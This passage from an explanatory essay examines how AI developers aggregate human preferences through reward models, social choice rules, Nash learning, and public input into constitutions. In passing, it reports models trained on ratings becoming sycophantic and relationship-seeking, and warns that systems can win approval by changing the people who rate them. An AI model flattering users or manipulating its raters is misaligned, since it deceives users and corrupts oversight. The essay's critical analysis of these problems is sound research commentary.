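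The fit has to match each answer's average win rate, but it can get individual pairs wrong. Suppose the company adds answer C, a clumsier wording of the question in B. The 55 annotators who like the letter rank A first, then B, then C, and the other 45 rank B first, then C, then A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda score | Reward score, with A set to 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
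| A | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 | 0 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 | 0.53 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 | −0.99 |

A wins when A and B are the only options. Adding C makes B win, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The reward model now predicts that 63% of annotators will pick B over A, but only 45% do.

The next stage of training can turn this small lead into a very large one. Halpern and colleagues give the ideal result of that stage, in which an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(*k* × score), where *k* measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. If A and B start out equally likely, B becomes 1.7 times as likely as A when *k* is 1. When *k* is 10, B becomes about 200 times as likely, so users would almost never see the letter, even though most annotators preferred it.

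The result could reverse if developers take a majority vote on each pair before they fit the model, as many do to remove what they regard as noise. The reward model then ranks answers by how many of these head-to-head votes they win, a method called the Copeland rule. A wins both of its votes, so it comes first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can also change the result by lying. If the 55 people who like the letter all claimed to prefer C to B, B's Borda score would fall to 0.45 and C's would rise to 0.5, so A would win with 0.55. A few paid annotators working separately would struggle to do this, but an organised group of users pressing feedback buttons might succeed.

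### Near-duplicates and inoffensive answers

Near-duplicates are common in this kind of data because developers get candidate answers by sampling a model repeatedly, and the model tends to give the same answer in slightly different words. In the example, B benefits because it beats a worse near-duplicate of itself.

Adding a copy of a third answer can also change which of two answers ranks higher, even if nobody can tell the copies apart. Suppose A still beats B 55% of the time, A beats a poor answer D 70% of the time, and B beats D 78% of the time. A has the higher Borda score, 0.625 against 0.615. If the model also produces a paraphrase of D, the poor answer counts twice, and B leads by 0.67 to 0.65.

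Halpern and colleagues describe a repair by Ariel Procaccia and others, which weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closest to it. The two versions of D would share a single answer's weight, and A would stay ahead. But the repair doesn't help A against B and C. Its guarantee assumes that annotators split almost evenly between near-identical answers, and everyone here prefers B to C. Even if A had half the total weight and B and C a quarter each, B would still win. Someone also has to choose a measure of distance between answers, and it shouldn't count two letters as close when they differ only by the word "not".

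The same percentages could describe a different situation, in which C refuses to write the letter and tells the user to keep the job. A's supporters still rank A over B over C, and the others still rank B over C over A. B is now a compromise that nobody ranks last, while 45% of annotators rank A last. The Borda count favours answers like B, which many people find acceptable, over answers that some people love and others hate. Critics say this rewards blandness. A chatbot trained this way might learn to ask a polite question whenever annotators disagree about what to do.

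Whether B deserves to win seems to depend on whether C is a real alternative or a clumsy copy of B, but the reward scores are the same in both cases. If C is a real alternative, the 45 annotators have told the company that they prefer even a refusal to the letter, whereas if it is a copy, they have only repeated that they prefer B's approach.

### Arrow's theorem

A company might hope to find a rule without these faults. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

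- It works whatever rankings people have, and always produces a complete and consistent ranking for the group.
- If everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranks X above Y.
- The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how each person ranks X and Y. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

The reward model in the example fails the third condition, since adding C reversed the order of A and B. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) explains that decades of work on Arrow's theorem point to weakening this condition, because the alternatives would give too much power to one person or a small group. This failure alone is therefore not a reason to abandon the Borda count.

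It does mean that developers have to choose among imperfect rules, and the choice can matter a great deal. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The Borda count picks C. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and then counts again, picks A. Ranked pairs picks B. It compares the options two at a time and, when the majorities conflict, sets aside the narrowest one.

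Real reward models can also fail Arrow's second condition. The Borda theorem assumes that training can set each answer's score freely. But a real model calculates every score from the same internal features, so that it can score answers no annotator has seen. Suppose its only feature was length, and annotators usually liked longer answers. If everyone preferred one short answer to a slightly longer one, the model would still give the longer one a higher score. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that such failures can happen with a broad family of training penalties, including the Bradley–Terry one, when scores are a weighted sum of fixed features. Later work extended the result to more complex models.

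Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should therefore use social choice theory, the mathematical study of rules for combining preferences, to decide who gives feedback, in what form, and how to combine it. They expect this to make systems fairer, more accurate on factual questions and more widely accepted. A company can use the theory to work out what its current rule does, but the theory doesn't settle whether pleasing a majority matters more than avoiding everyone's last choice. The company still has to defend its answer to that question on ethical grounds.

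### What comparisons hide

A comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. They vote against answers that mention the grant, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This saves the richer students a few seconds, but some poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

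Only some kinds of disagreement cause the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if differences between people affect every answer's value in the same random way, the reward model still ranks answers by their average value. It fails to do so when a few people care a great deal about one answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover this ranking from comparisons alone.

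Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much this can cost. They define a method's distortion as

the best achievable average utility / the average utility that the method achieves

in the worst case over all possible groups of people. A distortion of 2 means that people could end up with half as much as they might have had. The average is Harsanyi's weighted sum with equal weights, and everyone's utilities are on a common scale from 0 to 1.

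Suppose 20% of students are poorer and value an answer about grants at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the richer 80% value the grant answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. Students follow the Boltzmann choice model described earlier, with reliability β = 5. The poorer students pick the grant answer over another one 99% of the time, and the richer students pick the other answer 62% of the time. The grant answer therefore wins 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.38, or about half, of its comparisons. Every other answer also wins about half, so a method that uses one comparison from each student can only pick the best answer by chance. Yet the grant answer has an average utility of 0.2, compared with 0.08 for each of the others.

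The grant answer has a chance here because the richer students choose inconsistently. If everybody always picked the answer they preferred, the grant answer would lose 80% of its comparisons, and the data would not show that the majority hardly cared. The worst case can therefore be worse when annotators are more reliable.

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

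(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many possible answers. A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves this minimum. It doesn't give answers a single score. It sets up a game between two versions of the chatbot, in which each tries to produce answers that people would prefer to the other's. Training looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat on average.

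| β | How often people pick an answer worth 1 to them over one worth 0 | Worst-case distortion, Nash learning | Upper limit on worst-case distortion, RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

RLHF's actual worst case lies somewhere between the last two columns, and for large β it is at least about twice Nash learning's. These figures assume no limit on how much training can change the chatbot. In practice, developers limit how far it can move from its original behaviour. Under such a limit, Nash learning's guarantee stays the same, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. This can happen when most comparisons involve an answer that the chatbot can hardly ever give. Fitting the reward model to those comparisons gets that answer's score roughly right but makes the scores less accurate for the two answers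 that the chatbot actually has to choose between.

In the resignation example, Nash learning would always give answer A, because a majority prefers it to both B and C. With Conitzer and colleagues' 23 voters, no answer beats both of the others, since 12 voters prefer A to B, 13 prefer B to C, and 15 prefer C to A. Nash learning would then give B 64% of the time, A 27% and C 9%. Random answers may accurately reflect a divided public, but two users who asked the same question could get opposite advice. And when one answer does beat all the others, a majority of 55% gets its way every time, which the Borda count sometimes prevents.

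These are worst cases, and nobody knows how close real populations come to them. A company could avoid some of the loss by collecting more data from each annotator. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons from each annotator can be enough to work out what types of people there are and how strongly each type feels. How long someone takes to choose also gives some indication of how much they care.

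### Who the annotators are

The Borda score averages over the people who give feedback, so it depends on who they are. Conitzer and colleagues note that researchers had mostly recruited them through online labour platforms such as Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI. They suggest borrowing methods for choosing representative citizens' assemblies, or letting the people affected by a system elect representatives or delegate to them.

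In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues tried to widen the group. In late 2023 they paid 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, £9 an hour to talk to 21 language models about anything they liked, about their values, or about something controversial where they lived. The sample included groups of 300 from the UK and 300 from the US, chosen to match each country's census on age, gender and ethnicity. The full sample was still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and everyone in it spoke English.

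Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100. Unlike comparisons, these scores show how strongly someone prefers one answer to another. But Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that ratings are harder to give and less comparable between people, since two people who like an answer equally may score it 70 and 90.

Participants also rated how much different qualities mattered in a model, on a scale from 0 to 100. They largely agreed about factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness (averages between 86 and 89, standard deviations of about 15). They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their values (average 54, standard deviation 26). These ratings are evidence of what people look for, but they don't always predict which answer people choose, because two people can both want an accurate answer about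 immigration and disagree about which answer is accurate.

For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026) re-recruited 530 PRISM participants two years later and had each person talk to four models without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary version of Llama, one had a description of the user in its instructions, one was trained further on everybody's PRISM ratings, and one was trained further in a way that also took account of the user's own ratings. People preferred both of the further-trained models to the other two. But the model that used their own ratings was only marginally better than the one trained on everybody's, which suggests that these people's preferences had a lot in common.

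The result doesn't show that the users agreed about everything. The personal model relied on two-year-old ratings from a handful of conversations per person, so it may have had too little information about each user. The pooled model could also have adapted to people indirectly, because those who ask similar questions often want similar answers.

### Keeping disagreement visible

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single score. The range is wider when annotators disagree more about the answer. The model learns these ranges from ordinary comparisons, without data on who made them.

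The researchers tested the idea on a public Anthropic dataset in which some annotators picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. A reward model trained on all the data gets no label for which instruction each annotator followed, so the two aims look like disagreement. They gave the model pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing harm, and counted how often it preferred the harmful answer.

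| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with annotators on helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single score, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score, all data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, judged by the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, judged by the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Judging answers by the low end of their range of scores roughly halved the failures of the ordinary model and lowered helpfulness by two percentage points. This works because an answer that some annotators consider dangerous has a very low score at that end, however helpful others find it.

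The same caution could do harm elsewhere. Students disagree sharply about the answer on Pell Grants, so a model that avoids disagreement would tend to reject it, even though the disagreement was a reason to look more closely at who wanted the answer. The company can't learn that from the range, but it can use the range to identify prompts that somebody ought to examine.

### Different answers for different people

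A company could instead give different answers to different people. If it knew which students came from poorer families, it could tell them about grants and tell the others something else.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning so that each group gets the same worst-case guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population, even when groups overlap. Someone can be young, religious and a nurse, and training a separate model for every combination of ten such groups could require 1,024 models. The method instead learns from each group's comparisons and combines the results for each user, so that no group would, on average, much prefer any single fixed mixture of answers to the answers it gets. If almost everyone in a group has the same favourite answer, the group's distortion approaches 1, the value at which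 nothing is lost.

They tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person. The distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning and 1.08 with their method. Coffee is an easy case because people generally don't mind what others drink.

The method needs enough comparisons from each group. A company that samples users at random needs about fifty times as many comparisons overall to give the same guarantee to a group that makes up 1% of users as to one that makes up 50%. It also has to choose the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to. In the grant example, the company would have to ask students about their family income or guess it, and a wrong guess would hide the grant from someone who needed it. Grouping people by nationality or religion could also lead a chatbot to treat them as typical members of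 a group when they aren't.

Personal models avoid the choice of groups, but each has even less data. The usual solution, which PRISM-X also used, is to learn components that all users share and then estimate each user's mix of them. A person who wants something unusual may still get an answer close to the average. Halpern and colleagues warn that personal models could also narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. In PRISM-X, further training on ratings made models wordier, more sycophantic, and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. This happened with both pooled and personal ratings, so tailoring a model to each person doesn't remove the problem of rewarding approval, which OpenAI had with GPT-4o.

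Giving users separate answers also works only when each answer affects just the user who receives it. If a user wants help humiliating a colleague, a model fitted to that user may help, much as Robbie would have robbed strangers for Harriet. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that collecting each person's preferences doesn't settle how to combine them, and a company has to combine them when a decision affects several people at once.

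### If people mostly agree

Someone could object that the choice of aggregation method matters little because people want the same thing on most prompts. For example, everyone wants a chatbot to add up a column of figures correctly. When one answer is better for everyone, the Borda count and Nash learning both pick it, and a single reward model takes fewer resources than any of the alternatives. The small advantage of the personal model in PRISM-X and the broad agreement in PRISM about accuracy and helpfulness both support this objection.

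I think the reply is probably right about most prompts, but it treats every prompt as equally important. A student may ask a chatbot a hundred questions about homework and one about paying for college, and the last may matter more than all the others. Agreement among annotators can also mislead if the people who would disagree aren't among them. A company could keep one reward model for ordinary requests and use the range of scores to find the prompts that divide people. For those prompts, it could recruit more of the people with the most at stake, ask each of them for several comparisons and a rating, and have somebody read their reasons before choosing a rule.

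## Constitutions written with public input

A constitution sets out in words how a model should behave, so people outside the company can read it, criticise it and possibly help to write it. A reward model stores its values as numbers instead, so a user who dislikes a chatbot's behaviour can't point to the rule they object to.

### How a constitution enters training

Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, replaces some of the annotators' work with model judgments based on written principles. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* explains that a grader model picks whichever of two possible answers to a prompt better fits a principle. A preference model (another name for a reward model) learns from these decisions, and the rest of training proceeds as in RLHF.

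A constitution that members of the public helped to write in 2023 includes the principle "Choose the response that most respects human autonomy" and another that favours asking for clarification "to better understand what is required". Suppose the prompt is the midnight request for a resignation letter. A grader applying the first principle would probably pick the finished letter, while the second might lead it to pick the question about other jobs. The grader applies one principle at a time, picked at random, so neither outranks the other, but an idea that appears in several principles has more influence than one that appears once.

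### A thousand Americans and 1,127 statements

Anthropic ran the 2023 exercise with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in technology. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe how it worked and say they believe it was the first time anyone had trained a language model on principles from the public.

A survey company recruited a sample of 1,002 adults that matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. They cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each, and proposed 1,127 statements, of which moderators kept 275.

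Polis also sorted the participants into two groups of people who tended to vote alike. The researchers then scored each statement by what Polis calls group-aware consensus:

score = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

The score is high only if both groups support the statement. Suppose group A contains 80% of the participants. If 95% of group A and 60% of group B support a statement, it has 88% support overall but scores only 0.57. A statement with 86% support in each group has slightly less support overall but scores 0.74.

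The cutoff was 0.723, so the second statement would have gone into the constitution and the first would not. To set the cutoff, the researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in the constitution that Anthropic's staff had written for Claude, then went down the public's list from the top until they had 95 ideas too. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.72, so it would have just missed the cutoff.

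Finally, they merged similar statements and reworded them for the grader. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This produced 75 principles.

The researchers made many decisions on the public's behalf along the way.

| Decision | What the researchers did | An alternative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which public to ask | Sampled US adults | Include other countries, or start with groups such as Black in AI |
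| Whom to screen out | Admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family | Teach people about AI first |
| Which platform to use | Chose Polis, whose team they knew | Use a similar site, such as All Our Ideas or Remesh |
| Which examples to show | Wrote 21 opening statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution | Choose different examples |
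| When people could contribute | Required 30 votes before anyone could add a statement | Let people write first |
| What to remove | Removed duplicate, hateful, nonsensical, irrelevant and technically infeasible statements | Keep more of them |
| What counts as consensus | Multiplied the two groups' support | Count total votes |
| Where to stop | Matched the 95 ideas in Anthropic's text | Keep every statement and give popular ones more weight |
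| How to treat repetition | Merged similar statements | Keep them, so that popular ideas count for more |
| How to word principles | Rewrote them as instructions to a grader | Quote the public's words unchanged |
| How to train | Used the same prompts for both constitutions | Write prompts that fit the public's principles |

The screening may have mattered more than Huang and colleagues suggest. They assumed it would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But participants had to have read and talked about generative AI, which is a stricter requirement than having heard of one product. The researchers screened people because participants in unscreened pilots sent in off-topic statements. But this excluded people who never talk about AI, who may still have to deal with a chatbot when they contact their bank.

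Some of the moderation would also be harder to defend now. The moderators removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot in 2023 had no way to report anything. An assistant with access to a user's email does, and many people would want a say in whether it should.

Merging similar statements gave an idea proposed by many people no more weight than an idea proposed by one. Anthropic's own constitution kept its repetitions, including six uses of the word "harmless". Anthropic said it was not sure it had made the right trade-off. It also published the votes and a list of its judgment calls, so outsiders can at least see which decisions they might dispute.

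### What the public wanted and the company had missed

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) prints both the public's constitution and the company's. The company's has 58 principles and draws on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. About half of the concepts in the two texts overlap. The public put more emphasis on impartiality, and on behaviour it wanted rather than behaviour it wanted to prevent. It also asked for answers that are accessible to people with disabilities, which the company's text didn't specifically mention. Some of the public's principles, such as "Choose the response that has the most good qualities", are too vague to guide anyone.

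The public's text, which came from an American sample, also has less about other countries than the one Anthropic's staff wrote. Four of Anthropic's principles call for answers that would not offend people from non-Western or less industrialised countries. The public's 75 principles include nothing similar, although the researchers' opening statements included one about respecting non-Western perspectives.

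Anthropic's constitution also prefers the answer "least intended to build a relationship with the user". The public's constitution has no direct equivalent and asks for the friendliest response. Given what Kirk and colleagues later found about friendly chatbots and attachment, Anthropic's staff may have seen a risk that few members of the public had reason to consider in 2023.

### Two models, two constitutions

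Anthropic trained one small model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The models scored almost identically on tests of knowledge (72.3% for the public's model and 72.4% for the company's) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). On a test of social stereotypes, the public's model was less biased in all nine categories, with one of the largest improvements on disability.

People who talked to both models found them about equally helpful. On a separate rating for harm, the models differed by 22 Elo points, which means one won about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this difference only just significant. They label the rating "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it isn't clear which model was less harmful.

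The models' answers differed more noticeably on prompts that the researchers had written to bring out differences.

| Prompt | Model with the public's constitution | Model with Anthropic's constitution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Was the moon landing faked? | Said no and explained the evidence | Said it had no view |
| Should we ban dogfights to the death? | Said yes, because they are cruel | Declined to advise |
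| Tell me a very scary story about death | Declined | Told one |
| Are you able to learn new things? | "Absolutely!" | Said its training had fixed what it knew |

Each answer from the public's model fits one of its principles, such as preferring the least scary response or showing "learning from mistakes and improvement". But the last answer is misleading, because neither model could learn from its conversations, and it conflicts with the same constitution's repeated calls for truthfulness. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such conflicts for the model to resolve. They also had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its constitution.

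On questions from American opinion surveys, the model trained on the public's constitution answered less like Americans, whatever their political leaning, by 2 to 3 percentage points, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. That isn't necessarily a failure, because people can ask for an impartial chatbot without wanting it to share their politics.

### OpenAI asks about answers instead of rules

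Two years later, OpenAI ran a different kind of exercise on its Model Spec, the published rules for its models. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

Without reading the Model Spec, each participant looked at five to 20 prompts on subjects where people might disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT‑5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time. They agreed most on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity, and least on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

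The reasoning model's 80% agreement with participants is weaker evidence for the Model Spec than it sounds. If OpenAI compared answers one pair at a time, guessing would have produced 50% agreement. OpenAI also warns that the model had learned from data about human preferences, so its agreement with participants may be partly due to that data rather than the Model Spec.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes and tested whether they improved agreement. In the other, a researcher read people's reasons and drafted the changes. Unlike the automated method, the researcher picked up that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent.

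The proposals then went to an internal review, which adopted some and rejected or postponed others. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of OpenAI's post, describes three of the outcomes:

- OpenAI adopted a clarification that its models may write political content for a broad audience, whichever politician or party it concerns, as long as the content doesn't exploit the characteristics of particular people to manipulate them.
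- Many participants wanted political content tailored to particular people or groups. OpenAI refused because of the risk of individual political targeting on a large scale.
- A large share wanted the models to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but postponed the change until it had done more work on safeguards.

OpenAI has a good reason for refusing tailored political content. Someone who ranks four answers to one prompt is judging whether each answer is acceptable, and one persuasive letter to one voter may well be acceptable. The danger comes from sending a different letter to each of ten million voters, which participants weren't asked to consider. OpenAI likewise says that people judged erotica without thinking about children's safety or emotional reliance. But a company can nearly always find something that participants didn't consider. OpenAI could have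 given these participants the missing information and asked them again, but it did not check its final proposals with them.

The results also suggest why the typical statement in Anthropic's exercise divided people very little. Nearly everyone can support honesty and respect in the abstract. OpenAI asked about particular answers, and people disagreed with its rules about limits on speech. A company that wants to find disagreement should probably show people examples.

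### Who wrote the constitution of January 2026

The 2023 constitution written with public input was an experiment, and Claude continued to use Anthropic's own. But when Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle about respect for disability rights that came from the experiment.

Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer document in January 2026. The lead authors are Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, and Anthropic also credits several Claude models and many other contributors. In its announcement, Anthropic says it sought feedback from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, and expects to consult experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology on future versions of the document. It mentions no survey or vote. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) counted fifteen outside reviewers in the acknowledgements, two of them Catholic clergy.

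Comments from a bishop and a computer scientist may well improve a document, but the company chose them, and they represent only themselves. According to Lawfare, how much the constitution matters will depend partly on who outside the company may shape it.

The new format of Anthropic's constitution would also make a Polis vote difficult. Anthropic replaced standalone principles with explanations of its reasoning so that Claude could apply that reasoning to situations nobody had foreseen. People can vote on "The AI should be kind" in seconds, but not on several pages about how to balance honesty with compassion, because someone may accept the conclusion and reject the argument. They would need a way to propose changes to a shared text.

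OpenAI has not abandoned public input. In 2026 OpenAI said it was still investing in collective alignment.

### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system for drafting a shared text and named it the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who wrote about how people reach agreement through discussion. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) reports a test of the system with 5,734 participants. Small groups in the UK considered questions on divisive subjects such as Brexit, immigration and the minimum wage.

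Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works. For a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, the procedure has five steps:

1. Each person writes a short opinion with their reasons.
2. A language model drafts a batch of statements that the whole group might accept.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings.
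4. People rank the leading drafts themselves and criticise the winner.
5. The system writes new drafts that take account of the criticisms, and people vote again.

The process takes about 15 minutes. The predicted vote contributed more than any other part of the system to how strongly people endorsed the results. An earlier version added up the predicted strength of people's preferences instead, which can reward exaggeration.

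The researchers also had human mediators write statements for comparison. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements, and participants rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. This lead is modest. The machine's larger advantage is speed, since it wrote a statement in seconds while a person took several minutes.

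Groups were less divided after using the machine, whereas people who only read each other's opinions stayed just as divided. The researchers repeated the experiment with a sample that matched the UK population and again found that people on different sides moved in the same direction on some topics.

The system learned to write statements that people endorse, and people's opinions then moved towards a shared position. It is hard to know whether that movement is good. People may have understood each other better, or they may have found a fluent compromise persuasive, much as Carroll and colleagues warn that a system can win approval by changing the people who give it. Having them argue the question again several months later, without the machine, would help distinguish these explanations.

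The system's first drafts weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, and its revised drafts gave minority opinions more weight than that. A good mediator probably does the same for someone who raises an objection, but it also lets people gain influence by complaining.

Tessler and colleagues note that researchers have done relatively little to test such tools, and much of the later discussion concerns what the experiment measured. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. *Computation and Deliberation*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, argues that AI should support the human relationships involved in democratic participation. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that participants in the *Science* experiment never spoke to each other. Two neighbours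 who argue about immigration and stay on speaking terms gain something that endorsing the same statement doesn't give them.

### Whether asking the public is enough

Supporters of these exercises argue mainly from legitimacy, meaning that people have reason to accept a decision they disagree with because of how it was made. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that a small number of developers set the values of AI models, with little opportunity for the public to contribute. Huang and colleagues connect their method to Gabriel's argument for choosing principles fairly, and point out that every participant could propose statements and vote on equal terms.

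Tessler and colleagues give an encouraging precedent from American kidney policy. In the early 2000s, people objected that the rules for allocating kidneys might be unfair to the elderly and some other groups. After public consultations, officials adopted a new formula with ten variables, and doctors and patients' groups widely praised it. Unlike the surveys that Freedman and colleagues used, the process included patients, who had the most to lose, but it took 20 years.

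The disability principle supports a different argument, that the public notices things experts miss. One example is weak evidence, but Anthropic found it with almost no effort, and the model trained on the public's constitution became less biased about disability.

Both arguments are weaker when most of the affected people had no chance to take part. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their sample doesn't represent other countries or the will of the American public as a whole. OpenAI's sample was broader, but a thousand people across 19 countries is only about 50 per country, and the English requirement excludes most of the world. A company could run separate exercises in many countries, but it would then have to decide what to do when Americans and Indonesians want different things, and no rule from social choice theory is without faults.

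Consensus can also exclude the people with the greatest need. Multiplying the two groups' support prevents a large group from imposing a principle on a small one, but it does much less to help a small group get a principle adopted. Suppose everyone in group B needs a principle, while 65% of group A agree with it and the rest press "pass" because it doesn't affect them. The score is 0.65, so the principle fails even though nobody opposes it. The disability principle survived because most people without disabilities supported it. A principle that outsiders found unfamiliar would be less likely to pass.

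Disagreements are left out of the constitution in the same way. One of the researchers' opening statements said the AI should put the common good above individual rights, and another said it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. The groups split on both, so the constitution contains neither. A chatbot still has to answer questions about taxes and vaccines, and its answers will favor one side or the other. Because the constitution doesn't cover the subject, which side they favor depends on what the grader model learned earlier in training.

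A company can include everyone and still ignore their input. Anthropic and OpenAI each kept the final decision, and OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in its hierarchy. The public therefore had the least influence over the rules that users can't switch off. One test of such an exercise is whether it led the company to do anything it would not have done otherwise. Anthropic's disability principle seems to pass this test. OpenAI's clarification about political content is a weaker case, because OpenAI defines a clarification as consistent with its existing principles.

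These exercises still have value, since a company learns more by asking a thousand people than by asking its own staff. But getting the public's advice isn't the same as getting its consent, and Huang and colleagues themselves warn about invoking democratic legitimacy to justify a model's principles.

### Proposals for binding control

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, argue that the public should have control over AI and not only a chance to comment. They also think that a vote on a chatbot's rules comes too late, because developers have made many of the important choices by then. They identify points throughout development where people could decide collectively:

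- whether to build a system for a given use at all
- what data to collect, and how
- who labels the data, and what to do when labellers disagree
- which kind of model to use, since this affects its energy use and how well anyone can explain its decisions
- what to train the model to maximise, and how to trade accuracy against safety, fairness and cost.

Participants in Anthropic's exercise had no say on any of these. They could propose that the chatbot be kind, but they could not weigh in on whether Anthropic should build it.

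Most people have no opinion about model architectures, so Bachmann and colleagues suggest that regulators or civil society organisations could represent the public on technical questions. They also say that different groups may deserve different weight at different stages. To stop a company from overriding people with technical arguments, they want the public to set those weights democratically too, perhaps through a council advised by experts. But someone must choose the council's members, which again raises the question of who has standing.

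The paper describes its proposal as a framework and doesn't recommend any particular institution. The framework is meant to let auditors measure how much a finished system responds to people's preferences. A regulator could use such a measure, but would still need the legal power to act when a company did badly.

Binding control would also require a lot of people's time. *Habermolt* (2026) observes that AI mediators reduce the work of mediating, but participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It explores having an AI representative deliberate on each person's behalf. A representative could attend far more meetings than a person could, but it would need accurate information about what that person wants, including on questions they have never considered. Without that information, the company would be following the guesses of a model that somebody else had trained.

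A more modest arrangement would give the public binding power over a few questions and have a body independent of the company run the vote. That body would choose the sample, moderate the statements and set the threshold before anyone saw the results. The company could still veto a result for serious safety reasons, provided it published those reasons and put the question to participants again with the information they had lacked. OpenAI's refusal to allow tailored political messages might well survive such a vote, and people on the losing side would have a better reason to accept it.
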